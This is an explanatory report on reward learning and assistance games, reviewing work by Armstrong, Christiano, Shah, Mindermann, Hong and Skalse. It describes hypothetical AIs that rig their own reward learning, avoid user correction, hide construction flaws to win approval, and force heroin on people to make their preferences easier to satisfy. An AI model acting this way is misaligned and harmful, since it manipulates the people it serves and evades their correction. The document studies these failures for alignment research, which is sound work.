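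A process is riggable if and only if someone could replace its reward functions with others, keeping the structure of the learning rule, so that the optimal plan accepts a guaranteed loss under every new one. A particular riggable system may therefore never accept such a loss, but that depends on which rewards it is choosing between.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained simulated agents on a four-by-three grid. Money lies one square north of the start and a stethoscope one square south. The father stands one square west and the mother two squares east. The money is worth 10 to a banker and the stethoscope 1 to a doctor. Every move reduces the reward by 0.1, including the move that reaches the money or stethoscope. A standard agent gives the two careers equal weight until it asks a parent. The researchers compared it with a reference agent that treats the mother's answer as correct and,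 if it knows what she would say, acts on that answer without asking her. They trained both with Q-learning, a common reinforcement-learning method, and repeated each set-up 1,000 times.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent learns to do | Its score by its own reckoning | Its score if the mother is right | Reference agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
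| Both "doctor" | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father and obey | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, "banker" or "doctor" equally likely | Ask the father and obey | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent knows what the mother will say but walks over to hear it anyway, because only the spoken answer changes its reward function. The detour lowers its reward by 0.4 under either career. The second row is worse, because the agent knows that either parent would say "doctor" and avoids both, since it can count half of the banker's reward while it remains undecided. In the third row, the process is unriggable, yet the agent asks the father only because he is nearer, and it loses more than half of its apparent score when the mother's answer is what counts.

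These agents had 36 possible states and a hand-written learning rule. The experiments confirm that ordinary training produces the behaviour the theory predicts, but they don't show how often practical systems have such a rule.

### Why a fixed average is not enough

In the 2016 thread, Christiano described learning as unbiased when it conserves expected evidence for any sequence of actions. Armstrong replied that this was not enough, because an AI that forces a person to answer at random also meets this condition.

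The 2020 paper gives a starker example from chess. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent's reward is 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the colours, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. It still has an even chance of getting the reward function that favours white, so the average is unchanged and the process is unriggable. But the swap makes the reward easier to earn, because losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one.

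*Rigged reward learning*, an earlier post by Armstrong, gives a household example and credits this version to Taylor. A robot expects its owner home in an hour and thinks the owner is equally likely to want tidying or cooking. It flips the switch that sets its goal at random and starts work instead of waiting. If an hour of the right chore is worth 1, a robot that guesses expects 0.5, while one that has randomised its goal expects the full 1. The owner is no better off, since the robot still does the wrong chore half the time.

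The post explains the incentive with a graph of the highest score the agent could expect without learning anything more, plotted against its current probability for one of the candidates. The curve is convex and usually sags in the middle, because an agent that is sure of its goal can devote itself to one task. Moving the probability towards 0 in some cases and 1 in others therefore raises the expected score, even if the average probability stays the same. This is why asking a question is normally worthwhile, but it also gives the agent an incentive to toss a coin and treat the result as an answer.

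An AI with one model and a fixed unknown reward function cannot gain like this. If P and Q agree, the denominator cancels in Taylor's formula as it did in the proof, and the score becomes

score(a) = Σᵣ Q(r) · Σₕ Q(h | r, a) · Σ_w P(w | a, h) · r(w).

The formula now applies each candidate reward function r only to the outcomes that the AI forecasts for people who have r. A coin toss unrelated to r doesn't benefit those people, so it adds nothing to the score. This is a stronger guarantee than a fixed average, and it requires the AI to use the same joint distribution of preferences and responses for inferring what people want and for predicting their reactions.

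Even so, the guarantee covers only the AI's learning. A critic commenting on Armstrong's summary imagined an agent that is certain, whatever happens, that its reward is the amount its teacher smiles. Its learning process cannot be rigged, but it has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. This example doesn't contradict the theorems, which don't show that the reward function is a good one. The critic objected that a reader might take "uninfluenceable" to mean that the teacher is safe.

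The word "uninfluenceable" has since acquired a second meaning. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) studies people whose preferences change over time, and calls a setting uninfluenceable if those preferences would develop in the same way whatever the AI did, even if it did nothing. The 2020 definition instead concerns the process by which the AI settles on a reward function.

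### A robot that avoids feedback

Christiano's delivery robot has a different fault, which better forecasts would not fix. It treats the user's likelier destination, home, as certain. If it passes the restaurant, the user will redirect it to the office 40 per cent of the time, so it values that route at only 0.6 and, by its own standard, should accept any detour that loses less than 0.4. The robot judges outcomes by its current opinion, so it has nothing to gain from any answer and something to lose, whereas the heroin AI seeks out favourable answers because it judges outcomes by the opinion it will hold later.

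Simple patches do not help. In the Arbital essay, Christiano points out that a robot that ignored corrections would still take the detour if the user might switch it off. A robot that failed to foresee changes in its own goals could go round in circles and still wouldn't seek out information.

One of Christiano's two proposed fixes is to let the robot learn users' preferences about its own conduct. If asked whether the robot should avoid them to escape correction, users would predictably say no, and the robot can learn this the same way it learns where to deliver. It then learns something closer to a set of robust instructions than to a description of the user's values. Christiano considers this fix more ad hoc than the other, but easy to adapt to machines with limited memory and approximate reasoning.

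The other fix, which follows a proposal by Daniel Dewey, is to score plans by the robot's final posterior. This posterior must account for future interactions with the user, because using only past interactions would reproduce the original fault. Christiano finds this fix more attractive in principle and fairly easy to build in simple domains, but philosophically subtle when the robot cannot compute the posterior.

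Armstrong's reply in the 2016 thread shows that the second fix depends on how the designer defines what the user wants. Suppose driving to the office uses more energy, which lowers the robot's score by 0.1. If the robot asks honestly, its expected score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96. If the designer has defined "the user wants home delivery" as "the user says so when asked", a robot that can force the user to say "home" scores 1. If the designer instead treats the answer as evidence of a fixed underlying preference, as Christiano thought far more natural, the robot learns nothing from a forced answer, provided that the model it learns from includes the effect of the force.

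## Why a good predictor of behaviour may not reveal what people want

A designer could avoid a mismatch by using one accurate model of the person for both jobs, but Q could still be wrong however many forecasts were correct. As the pantry example showed, records of behaviour can test P but not Q.

Some recent methods separate predicting behaviour from inferring what people want. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), the learner first estimates which actions people take in each situation, which is an ordinary prediction problem. It then infers a reward function by assuming that their choices are noisily optimal. If that assumption is false, the second step still produces a specific reward function, but it may not be the one people actually have.

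Choosing a model by its predictive accuracy can even lead a designer to pick one that is wrong about what people want. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict every day correctly, but small errors in how it links the work to the goal might push its accuracy below 99 per cent.

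Steinhardt and Evans argue that we can't count on the correct account to predict finer details better, such as how the person goes about the work, because similar expectations have failed before. When they wrote, the language models that best predicted the next word treated text as a chain of words and ignored the tree structure that linguists find in sentences.

### One behaviour, many explanations

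Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an AI could infer about a person if its forecasts were already perfect. They modelled the person as a reward function and a planner. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all the person's rationality, habits and biases. It plays the same role as Q, except that it gives a definite action in each situation instead of a probability. The AI knows the policy and has to infer the reward function and the planner from it.

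Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any policy, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce that policy.

Suppose the pantry's owner only ever faces two choices. At the shop, the owner leaves the large bags of crisps on the shelf. At home, the owner eats any large bag that is there. At least five explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward function | How to help the owner |
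|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for leaving crisps at the shop, 1 for eating them at home, 0 for the alternatives | Change nothing, since the owner already gets the maximum |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for leaving crisps at the shop, −1 for eating them at home, 0 for the alternatives | Get the owner to do the opposite in both places |
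| Indifferent: behaves this way whatever the reward function | 0 for everything | Nothing makes any difference |
| Plans well at the shop, eats whatever is in reach at home | −1 for eating a bag, 0 for everything else | Keep crisps out of the house |
| Plans as badly as possible at the shop, eats whatever is in reach at home | 1 for eating a bag, 0 for everything else | Fill the house with crisps |

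The rational, anti-rational and indifferent planners are Mindermann and Armstrong's examples, applied here to crisps. The last two rows also illustrate their result that reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged. The rational explanation uses a compound reward function, like the one in Armstrong's heroin argument, because the owner wants to have no crisps when at the shop and to eat them when at home.

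All five explanations predict the same actions, so better forecasts cannot help the AI choose between them. Asking the owner does not solve the problem either, because the answer is also behaviour, and the AI needs a planner to interpret it.

Watching people in more settings resolves some of the ordinary ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares economists' methods with those of machine learning, cites a proof that a reward function learned from sufficiently different environments can be usable in new ones, even if the data do not fully identify it. But the ambiguity Mindermann and Armstrong describe can remain however many tasks the AI observes, because it concerns the planner, meaning how the person turns wants into actions. They also use a theorem by Tom Everitt and co-authors to show that an AI with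 no assumptions about the planner cannot limit its loss by acting cautiously. Whatever the AI does, its loss will be at least half the worst possible under some reward function compatible with the behaviour it has observed.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Preferring the simplest explanation gives little reason to reject the rational, anti-rational or indifferent ones. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward function. In any pair that fits the owner, running the planner on the reward function reproduces the owner's policy, so no such pair can be much shorter than the policy. The rational, anti-rational and indifferent explanations come close to this minimum, since each needs only the policy and a few extra instructions. The explanations in the last two rows are about as long as each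 other, because two minus signs turn one into the other.

The results hold for any programming language in which these operations are short. Someone could invent a language in which a single character represents the correct pair, but only if they already knew the correct pair.

Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the correct pair is longer than the simplest ones, because a realistic planner has to include the exact strength of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and the order of questions can change what someone reports about their own values. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity cannot distinguish an owner who wants restraint from one who loves crisps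 and shops badly.

The AI therefore needs what Mindermann and Armstrong call normative assumptions: assumptions about the reward function or the planner that it cannot get from observation alone. Three would be enough in the crisps example. If the owner cares only about how many crisps they eat, the AI can rule out the rational and anti-rational explanations, because both attach a reward to leaving bags at the shop. If the owner is not indifferent to that number, it can also rule out the all-zero reward function. Finally, if people choose better away from temptation than next to it, the AI should trust the choice at the shop and conclude that the owner wants restraint. All three assumptions are plausible, but the AI cannot confirm any of them from the owner's behaviour.

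Mindermann and Armstrong hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, would determine the rest. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational, which suggests that they share assumptions of this kind.

The choice of planner also affects what counts as manipulation. Mindermann and Armstrong propose that an AI may be manipulating someone when it pushes them into situations where their behaviour serves their own reward function very badly. By this standard, an AI that fills the house with crisps manipulates an owner who wants restraint, but not the owner in the rational explanation, because that owner never makes a mistake.

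Their AI only watches, as do the learners in the studies below. It can be wrong about the owner without gaining from the error, whereas the heroin AI could cause the response it learned from. These results show that Q can be wrong while P is right, but not that an AI will exploit the mismatch.

### Mistakes about actions, information and plans

A designer with sensible normative assumptions can still get the details of Q wrong. Steinhardt and Evans describe several ways this can happen, beginning with mistakes about what the person can do. If an AI wrongly treats an impossible action as one the person could have taken, it may infer that they strongly wanted to avoid it. The AI may also have trouble identifying what counts as an action. Suppose somebody in a video attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Labelling the blow as a choice already involves a disputable assumption about how the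 pilot's values relate to their behaviour.

An AI can just as easily be wrong about what a person knows. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an AI that assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk, not a drink. The person may also know something that the AI does not. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that healthcare data may omit things that the original decision-maker could see. A good decision can then look like a poor one, and the AI may learn a misleading reward function from it. Their method looks for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions appear optimal.

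People also learn what they like as they go. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* notes that earlier methods for modelling human error don't account for this, because they assume that a person's behaviour follows a fixed rule over time.

Long-term plans are hard to infer because most records are short or incomplete. An internet company may know that a student read course notes every evening, but not that the student passed the exam and got an internship. Delay is misleading too. Steinhardt and Evans ran a simulation in which Alice has nine days to do a tedious task and leaves it until the last possible day. A learner that assumed she acted optimally apart from random noise was very confident after six days that she didn't care about the task. When she finally did it, the learner attributed the whole sequence to noise and returned roughly to its starting estimate. A second learner,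 which allowed that Alice might give too much weight to immediate tedium, never became confident that she didn't care.

In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), the inferred rewards were far less accurate when the learner wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality than when it knew the person's biases. One simulated person looks only a few steps ahead, and so walks to a small reward nearby without noticing a larger one further away. A learner that assumes the person considered both infers that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one.

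### How much a small error matters

Designers are unlikely to have a perfect Q outside very narrow settings. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. In practice, designers therefore need to know whether a nearly correct Q gives a nearly correct reward function.

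*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies a learner that picks the reward parameters that make the observed actions most likely. The paper measures the error in the learner's model of human behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Hong and colleagues describe a worst case for choices from a continuous range. For any set of observations, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the learner's model predicts in every situation, but whose parameters the learner infers with a squared error more than half of the largest possible.

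In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown parameter determines which end of the range they prefer. This person prefers numbers near 0 but greatly overvalues a tiny interval next to 1. The interval is so small that the person's overall behaviour barely differs from what the learner's model predicts. If the learner sees only one choice, and that choice is 1, it wrongly concludes that the person prefers numbers near 1. Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall exactly on the actions that the learner observes.

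They also proved a more favourable result:

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) · D.

D is the average divergence between the person's real behaviour and the learner's model of it, across the situations the person encounters. c measures how sharply the log-probability of each action curves as the reward parameters change. Halving D halves the bound, but if c is very small, the bound is too loose to be useful.

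The result needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Many natural biases satisfy the condition, but Hong and colleagues found a simple exception on a three-by-three grid, where moving up is the best choice if the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

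Their experiments supported the favourable result. They simulated people who underestimated how often their moves would go astray, gave too little weight to the future or were still learning the task. In each case, small errors in the model caused only small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The learner had to infer where the pad was, starting from a model of near-perfect play, and its estimate improved as the researchers mixed in more of the human behaviour.

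These tests were easy in that the learner had to infer only one number. The favourable bound is also little help in the pantry's case, because its Q is far from correct. If the owner values leaving the crisps one unit more than eating them, but eats nine bags out of ten, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 infers that the owner prefers eating them by ln 9, or about 2.2 units.

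### Which errors a learner can tolerate

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines which errors in Q still allow a correct conclusion when the learner has unlimited data. Its stricter test requires the learned reward function to rank every possible policy in the same order as the true one. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality can pass with a wrong value of β, but not with any other mistake. A wrong β only scales the inferred rewards up or down, which doesn't change the ranking. In the pantry example, the wrong β had a large effect on the estimate because the pantry had seen only one bag eaten and was choosing between two reward functions of fixed size.

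Their weaker test requires only that the learned and true reward functions have the same best policies. The Boltzmann learner passes if, in every situation, the person is more likely to take the best action than any other, however their mistakes are distributed. It fails even this test with an owner who wants restraint but eats nine bags out of ten. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error.

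The discount factor, which sets how much less later rewards count, has to be exactly right. Suppose someone's reward function might include a gain of 90 for going to a certain place and a loss of 100 on the following step. If the person's discount factor is 0.9, the two cancel, because 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the person's behaviour cannot reveal whether they are part of what the person wants. At a discount factor of 0.95, they are worth 90 − 95 = −5. If both are multiplied by a thousand, they still cancel at 0.9, but at 0.95 they are worth −5,000, which could outweigh everything else in the reward function.

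*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that an error, however small, in the discount factor or in the assumed effects of the person's actions can leave the learned reward function almost unrelated to the true one. Published estimates of how heavily people discount the future vary widely, so a designer is unlikely to find the exact value.

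They also prove that a tiny change in behaviour can reverse the learner's conclusion. Suppose the owner prefers leaving a bag to eating it by only 0.02 units. With β = 1, Boltzmann rationality implies that the owner eats it 49.5 per cent of the time. If a habit raises this to 50.5 per cent, the learner infers that the owner prefers eating it by 0.02 units. The inferred preference is off by 0.04, so the squared error, which Hong and colleagues use, is negligible at 0.0016. Skalse and Abate's measure compares how reward functions rank policies, so it gives the largest possible error because the order has reversed.

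The owner loses little from such a mistake over one bag. But Skalse (2025) proves, in the doctoral thesis *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that a designer cannot avoid the problem just by excluding reward functions whose numbers are all small. Large gains and losses can also cancel, as the 90 and the 100 did, so that the person's choices make almost no difference to the total reward.

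The two groups also reach different conclusions about errors in the discount factor. Hong and colleagues' bound implies that a small error causes only a small error in the inferred reward. But they assume that a single reward function fits the observations best, which rules out hidden items like the 90 and the 100. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases. The assumption was reasonable in Hong and colleagues' experiments, where they had fixed everything about the reward function except one number.

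A more recent result is also favourable, but only for people whose behaviour fits a reward function close to their true one. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the reward function a learner infers from such a person carries over to new environments about as well as the person's own slightly mistaken objective would. The result doesn't apply to the Doritos owner, because the reward function that best fits the eating has the opposite sign to the true one.

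Knowing something about the reward function in advance may help. Skalse suggests that a mistaken view of what actions lead to might matter less if rewards depend only on the situation and the action, not on what happens next. A wrong discount factor might matter less if only one step in the task carries a reward. Both restrictions are claims about what people want, so they are normative assumptions too. More accurate forecasts of behaviour would not confirm them.

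## The dispute over whether assistance games contain the mismatch

The learners in those studies only watched people. In an assistance game the AI also acts, so a false Q can affect what it does to the person it is learning from. Since 2016 critics have argued that such an AI would manipulate people, and defenders have replied that the game does not allow a second model of the person. For some time neither side addressed the other's argument, partly because their examples did not make clear which model the AI used to infer what people want and which it used to predict their reactions.

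### Three cases from a 2016 colloquium

In June 2016, researchers at a colloquium series of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Tom Everitt, looked for ways in which an assistance game could go wrong. They had heard Hadfield-Menell speak and thought highly of the proposal. They accepted that it could cope with a person who chose noisily or had a slight bias. But they objected that the AI assumes the person plays the game optimally, and keeps acting on that assumption even when the assumption is false according to its own model of the world.

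In one case, a person wants to solve a mathematical puzzle but can't do it without a hint. The AI knows the solution and can give a hint for a small penalty. But it assumes the person is an optimal player, who would solve the puzzle unaided if they wanted to, so it expects a hint to achieve nothing and withholds it. The person gives up, and the AI concludes that they never wanted to solve the puzzle.

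The original case has no numbers, so suppose that solving the puzzle is worth 10 to someone who wants to and 0 to someone who doesn't, that the AI thinks the two equally likely, and that giving a hint subtracts 1. An AI that assumes optimal play both when inferring and when predicting expects a score of 5 without the hint and 4 with it, so it gives no hint. An AI with an accurate P and the same Q predicts that the person will give up without a hint, which it would interpret as a lack of interest, so it expects a score of 0. With a hint, it expects half of all people to solve the puzzle, for a score of 4, so it gives the hint. More accurate predictions correct the mistake here, whereas they caused the one in the heroin example.

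The repair depends on the payoffs, though. If giving up were worth 10 to someone with no interest in the puzzle, the AI with the accurate P would score withholding the hint at 10 and giving it at 9. It would predict that the person would give up, and that it would then conclude they had wanted to. Withholding the hint would actually be worth only 5.

In another case, a person has circular preferences. Offered two options at a time, they take A over B, B over C, and C over A. Offered all three, they take A a sixth of the time, B a third and C half. The AI thinks it equally likely that B is worth 10 and C is worth 5, or the other way round. A is worth 0 either way, and showing all three options reduces the payoff by 1. An optimal player would pick the option worth 10 from B and C alone, so the AI shows only those two. The person takes B, and the AI becomes confident that B is better. If it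 had shown all three, the person would most likely have taken C. The AI has no incentive to favour either conclusion, since showing two options avoids that reduction under both hypotheses, but it never sees the choices that would have cast doubt on the conclusion it reached.

In the case that most worried the group, an AI builds a house and a person either approves it or has it torn down. If the AI builds openly, the house is flawless 80 per cent of the time. The AI can also build in a way that hides any flaws, and this always works. An openly built house is worth 10 if the person approves it, and any house they tear down is worth 0. The AI doesn't know how the person feels about manipulation. Approving a house built to hide flaws is worth −100 if they object to manipulation and +11 if they think it is wonderful.

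The AI assigns probability q to the person thinking manipulation is wonderful. Building openly is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. If the AI hides flaws, an optimal player who objects to manipulation would see through it and tear the house down, for a value of 0, while one who likes manipulation would approve, for a value of 11. An AI that assumes optimal play both when inferring what the person wants and when predicting their reaction therefore values hiding flaws at 11q. It hides them only if 11q is more than 8, so q must be above 8/11, or about 0.73.

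A real person cannot see the hidden flaws and approves the house whatever they think of manipulation. Suppose the AI knows this but still infers preferences as if the person played optimally. It predicts that the person will approve and that the approval will convince it that they love manipulation. Hiding flaws then scores 11 for any q above zero. An AI that uses the accurate model for both prediction and inference learns nothing from the approval. It values hiding flaws at 11q − 100(1 − q), which is more than 8 only if q is above 108/111, or about 0.97.

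| Model used to forecast approval | Model used to interpret approval | The AI hides flaws if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal player | Optimal player | 0.73 |
| Real person | Optimal player | 0 |
| Real person | Real person | 0.97 |

At even odds, only the AI with two different models hides flaws, and the real expected value of its choice is −44.5. At q = 0.8, the AI that assumes optimal play throughout also hides flaws, at a real expected value of −11.2, and becomes certain that it was right once it receives approval.

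The group described hiding flaws as the game's cooperative solution, with the person rejecting a flawed house. That would be true for any q above zero if the −100 applied only to flawed houses and a person who objected still got 10 from a flawless one. But the group's payoffs assign a loss of 100 to every approved house of this kind, so it is true only if q is above 0.73.

Only the two-model AI has a mismatch. The game as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined it has no separate forecaster with a more accurate model of human behaviour than the rest of the AI uses. The group was right that optimal play is a dangerous assumption, but that assumption alone is enough to cause the failures in the puzzle and the circular preferences. According to one participant in the later discussion, Hadfield-Menell was aware of the difficulty and was considering an AI that would jointly weigh hypotheses about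 a person's psychology and their reward function.

### An actor that can trick its estimator

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who was then preparing a paper on assistance games, made the distinction explicit in a 2020 reply to a later post by Armstrong. He described two ways to build a system that learns what people want.

One way is to build an estimator and an actor separately. The estimator starts with probabilities over reward functions and updates them by Bayes' rule, assuming Boltzmann rationality. At the end of the episode, it scores the whole episode using its final probabilities. The actor has an accurate model of the world, perhaps because engineers trained it there, and chooses actions to maximise that score. Shah agreed with Armstrong that the actor's best policy is to rig the estimator, pushing it towards reward functions that are easy to satisfy, such as "the human loves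 heroin". This matches Taylor's formula, with the actor using P and the estimator using Q.

The other way is to write down one assistance game that describes the world well but assumes that the human is Boltzmann-rational, find the optimal policy for that game, and use that policy in the real world. Such an AI may still do harm, for example by giving someone heroin to find out whether they like it, then supplying all they want when they ask for more. But it would not give the first dose in order to produce the request, because it uses the same false model to predict the request and to interpret it.

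Shah's argument for the difference is that the game fixes the person's reward function, so a policy that rigged the learning would violate conservation of expected evidence and could not be optimal in the game. The argument does not establish how well the policy does outside the game. In the game, a person may want heroin in one episode and not in another, but cannot start wanting it during an episode. Shah allowed that real people may change in this way. If they do, the policy would be suboptimal, and its behaviour would depend on how it generalised to situations the game left out.

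Shah also identified two conditions under which an actor can trick an estimator. Either the estimator is uncalibrated, meaning its probabilities do not match how often things happen, or the actor gains information that the estimator lacks. The heroin example meets the first condition, since Q assigns the favourable answer a probability of 0.44 although everyone who has had the drug gives that answer.

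The second condition matters because it can arise even without an error in the estimator. Suppose 40 per cent of people want a gym membership, which is worth +5 to them and −5 to everyone else. Those who want one always say yes when asked. The others say yes on 40 per cent of evenings, when they are too tired to refuse anything. An estimator given these figures but unable to detect tiredness raises the probability that a person wants the membership from 0.40 to 0.40/0.64 = 0.625 after a "yes". The membership's expected value is then +1.25, so the system signs the person up. After a "no", the system does nothing and scores 0.

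The actor can see who is tired. If it asks on a tired evening, it always gets a "yes", which scores 1.25. If it asks on a rested evening, only the 40 per cent who want the membership say "yes", so the expected score is 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5. The actor therefore waits until people are tired. But asking a tired person is really worth −1, because the AI learns nothing from the answer, while asking a rested one is worth 0.4 × 5 = +2. The estimator's figures were right on average until the actor began choosing the evenings.

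In Shah's view, a designer who trains an actor against a fixed update rule has in effect trained only half of the system. The solution to an assistance game is the policy that earns the most reward under the prior. Finding it is something like training both halves together, so that at the optimum the actor has no information that the estimator lacks. Shah was therefore puzzled that anyone would pair a clever actor with a dumb estimator. The only parallel he could find was a forced one with iterated amplification, in which a slower "amplified" system trains a faster "distilled" one. The amplified system could count as the estimator, but it is meant to be the smarter of the two.

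Shah's argument holds for optimal policies. His qualification "at optimality" leaves open the possibility that, in a system that is only partly trained, the actor still has information that the estimator lacks.

### One agent with a bad assumption

Armstrong replied that the behaviour can arise without a division between actor and estimator. Suppose people refuse heroin if asked beforehand, but endorse it if someone forces it on them and asks afterwards. In Shah's account of rigging, the actor has learned both facts and exploits an estimator that has learned neither. But the two parts could learn both facts together. If they assume that people are rational, they will then look for a reward function that explains both facts. A compound one does, in which the person wants no heroin if asked first but wants it if it has been forced on them. Both parts can then agree that forcing heroin on the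 person is the best plan, without either exploiting the other.

Armstrong had worked out a numerical case of this kind in 2016, in *Heroin model*. The AI can either force heroin on a person or leave them alone. The person then responds in one of five ways, from strongly seeking heroin to strongly avoiding it. These responses have almost no value in themselves, but they reveal what the person wants. The AI considers 25 reward functions, one for each pairing of an attitude to heroin when forced with an attitude when not forced. The two attitudes are the same in five of these functions and differ in the other twenty, which are compound.

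The AI begins with sensible views. It gives a probability of 0.45 to strong dislike of heroin and 0.45 to mild dislike, and shares out the remaining 0.10 among the rest. Forcing heroin is worth −2 under strong dislike and −1 under mild dislike, and leaving the person alone is worth +2 and +1. Even if the whole of the remaining 0.10 went to strong liking, forcing heroin would score

0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.10 × 2 = −1.15,

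and leaving the person alone would score +1.15. The AI leaves them alone.

Then, before it acts, the AI learns that someone who has had heroin forced on them will strongly seek more, and someone who hasn't will mildly avoid it. Because the AI assumes that people are rational, only one of the 25 reward functions fits this behaviour, the one in which people strongly like heroin if it has been forced on them and mildly dislike it if not. Forcing heroin now scores 2 because it satisfies a strong desire, and leaving the person alone scores 1 because it satisfies only a mild one, so the AI forces the heroin.

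More information about people has made the AI worse, and watching them for longer would not reveal its mistake. Under a correct Q, anyone forced to take heroin would seek more of it, regardless of what they wanted before, so the drug-seeking would not be evidence of their preferences. The AI would infer mild dislike from the mild avoidance, so forcing heroin would score −1 and leaving the person alone +1.

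There is no mismatch in this model. Once the AI has learned how people behave, P and Q both predict with certainty that a forced dose leads to drug-seeking, so an engineer comparing them would find nothing wrong. Conservation of expected evidence also holds. At the start, the AI gave the compound reward function a low probability, so it had no reason to expect that learning about people would lead to it. Armstrong's post describes the AI as treating human preferences as a historical fact that it can't change, although it does change them in practice. In this report's terms, the AI has one misspecified model, and it causes harm as bad as any caused by the two-model AI.

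Armstrong added that being Bayesian can make the problem worse. A cruder system might draw no conclusions from behaviour that was forced on a person. A Bayesian AI has to find a reward function compatible with all its information, including how people would behave if it drugged them, even if it has never drugged anyone.

Charlie Steiner, another participant in the 2020 discussion, thought that the assistance game offered some protection because the human in it is a partner. A person who knew whether a second dose would be good for them would try to tell the AI. Armstrong agreed that this makes the game slightly safer than plain inverse reinforcement learning. But he thought the advantage would disappear for a very capable AI, which would already know in what circumstances a person would say "don't give me heroin". Hearing them say it would give the AI no new information, and its conclusions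 would depend entirely on the assumptions that connect behaviour to reward.

### A constant that nobody can observe

Soon after Armstrong posted the heroin model, a critic pointed out a gap in it. The person doesn't decide whether the AI forces heroin on them, so subtracting a constant from the "forced" half of a compound reward function doesn't change their behaviour. The critic subtracted 1,000, but 1.5 is enough to reverse Armstrong's result. Forcing heroin then scores 0.5 and leaving the person alone still scores 1, so the AI leaves them alone. The original and modified reward functions both fit everything the AI has observed or could observe, so its decision depends on which had the higher prior probability.

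A reader of *Heroin model* illustrated the point with an imaginary drug whose only effect is to cure its own terrible withdrawal symptoms. Nobody gains from the first dose, but anybody who has had it is better off taking more. People would seek the drug after a forced dose and avoid it otherwise, exactly as in Armstrong's model. They would be perfectly rational to do so, but the first dose would still harm them. Armstrong's own comparison was a harmless case with the same formal structure, in which the AI gives someone a sock and the person then looks for another.

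Armstrong answered that strong drug-seeking was meant to show that the reward was large. The critic asked why drug-seeking should be evidence of a high reward for getting heroin rather than of a bad experience when going without it. Armstrong agreed that this was a good point. He also accepted that comparing reward functions requires some common scale, but maintained that once the scale is set, the AI will choose whichever half of the compound is easier to satisfy.

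The critic then considered an event X that both the AI and the person can influence. A rational person who preferred the "X" half of the compound would try to make X happen, and one who preferred the other half would try to prevent it. If the person does neither, the AI should conclude that the two halves are worth about the same, so it has no reason to interfere with X. This argument requires people to understand what is at stake and have the power to act on it, so it does little for someone who doesn't know that the AI is considering a dose of heroin.

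They also disagreed about what to call the behaviour. The critic thought that "making preferences easier to satisfy" suggested an AI that would persuade someone to want the speed of light to exceed 100 metres per second, which is already true, when nothing in the model leads to that. Addicts may even want twice as much heroin as the AI can supply, which would make their preferences harder to satisfy. Armstrong saw heroin as a first step, after which the addicted person would confirm any reward function the AI named in return for a dose. An AI that assumed people were rational would believe this, because it would think nobody would misreport what they wanted most for so small a prize. The critic predicted that a precise version of this argument would have a flaw, probably the unobservable constant again.

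### Compound rewards inside the game

Armstrong later tried to state the criticism in the game's own terms. In *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, the AI's first move can be manipulative, such as a trick, a drug, brain surgery or effective propaganda. The person goes on to pursue one reward function if the AI makes that move and another if it doesn't. The AI doesn't know either function exactly but can predict that its first move will determine which one the person pursues. Nothing else about the first step matters, because no reward is available then and neither player's action otherwise changes what happens next.

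The AI could treat the person as partly irrational and look for a single true reward function behind the behaviour, but Mindermann and Armstrong showed that it would need normative assumptions to find one. Telling the AI which of its actions are manipulative would help, but a designer who could list them all would already have solved the problem.

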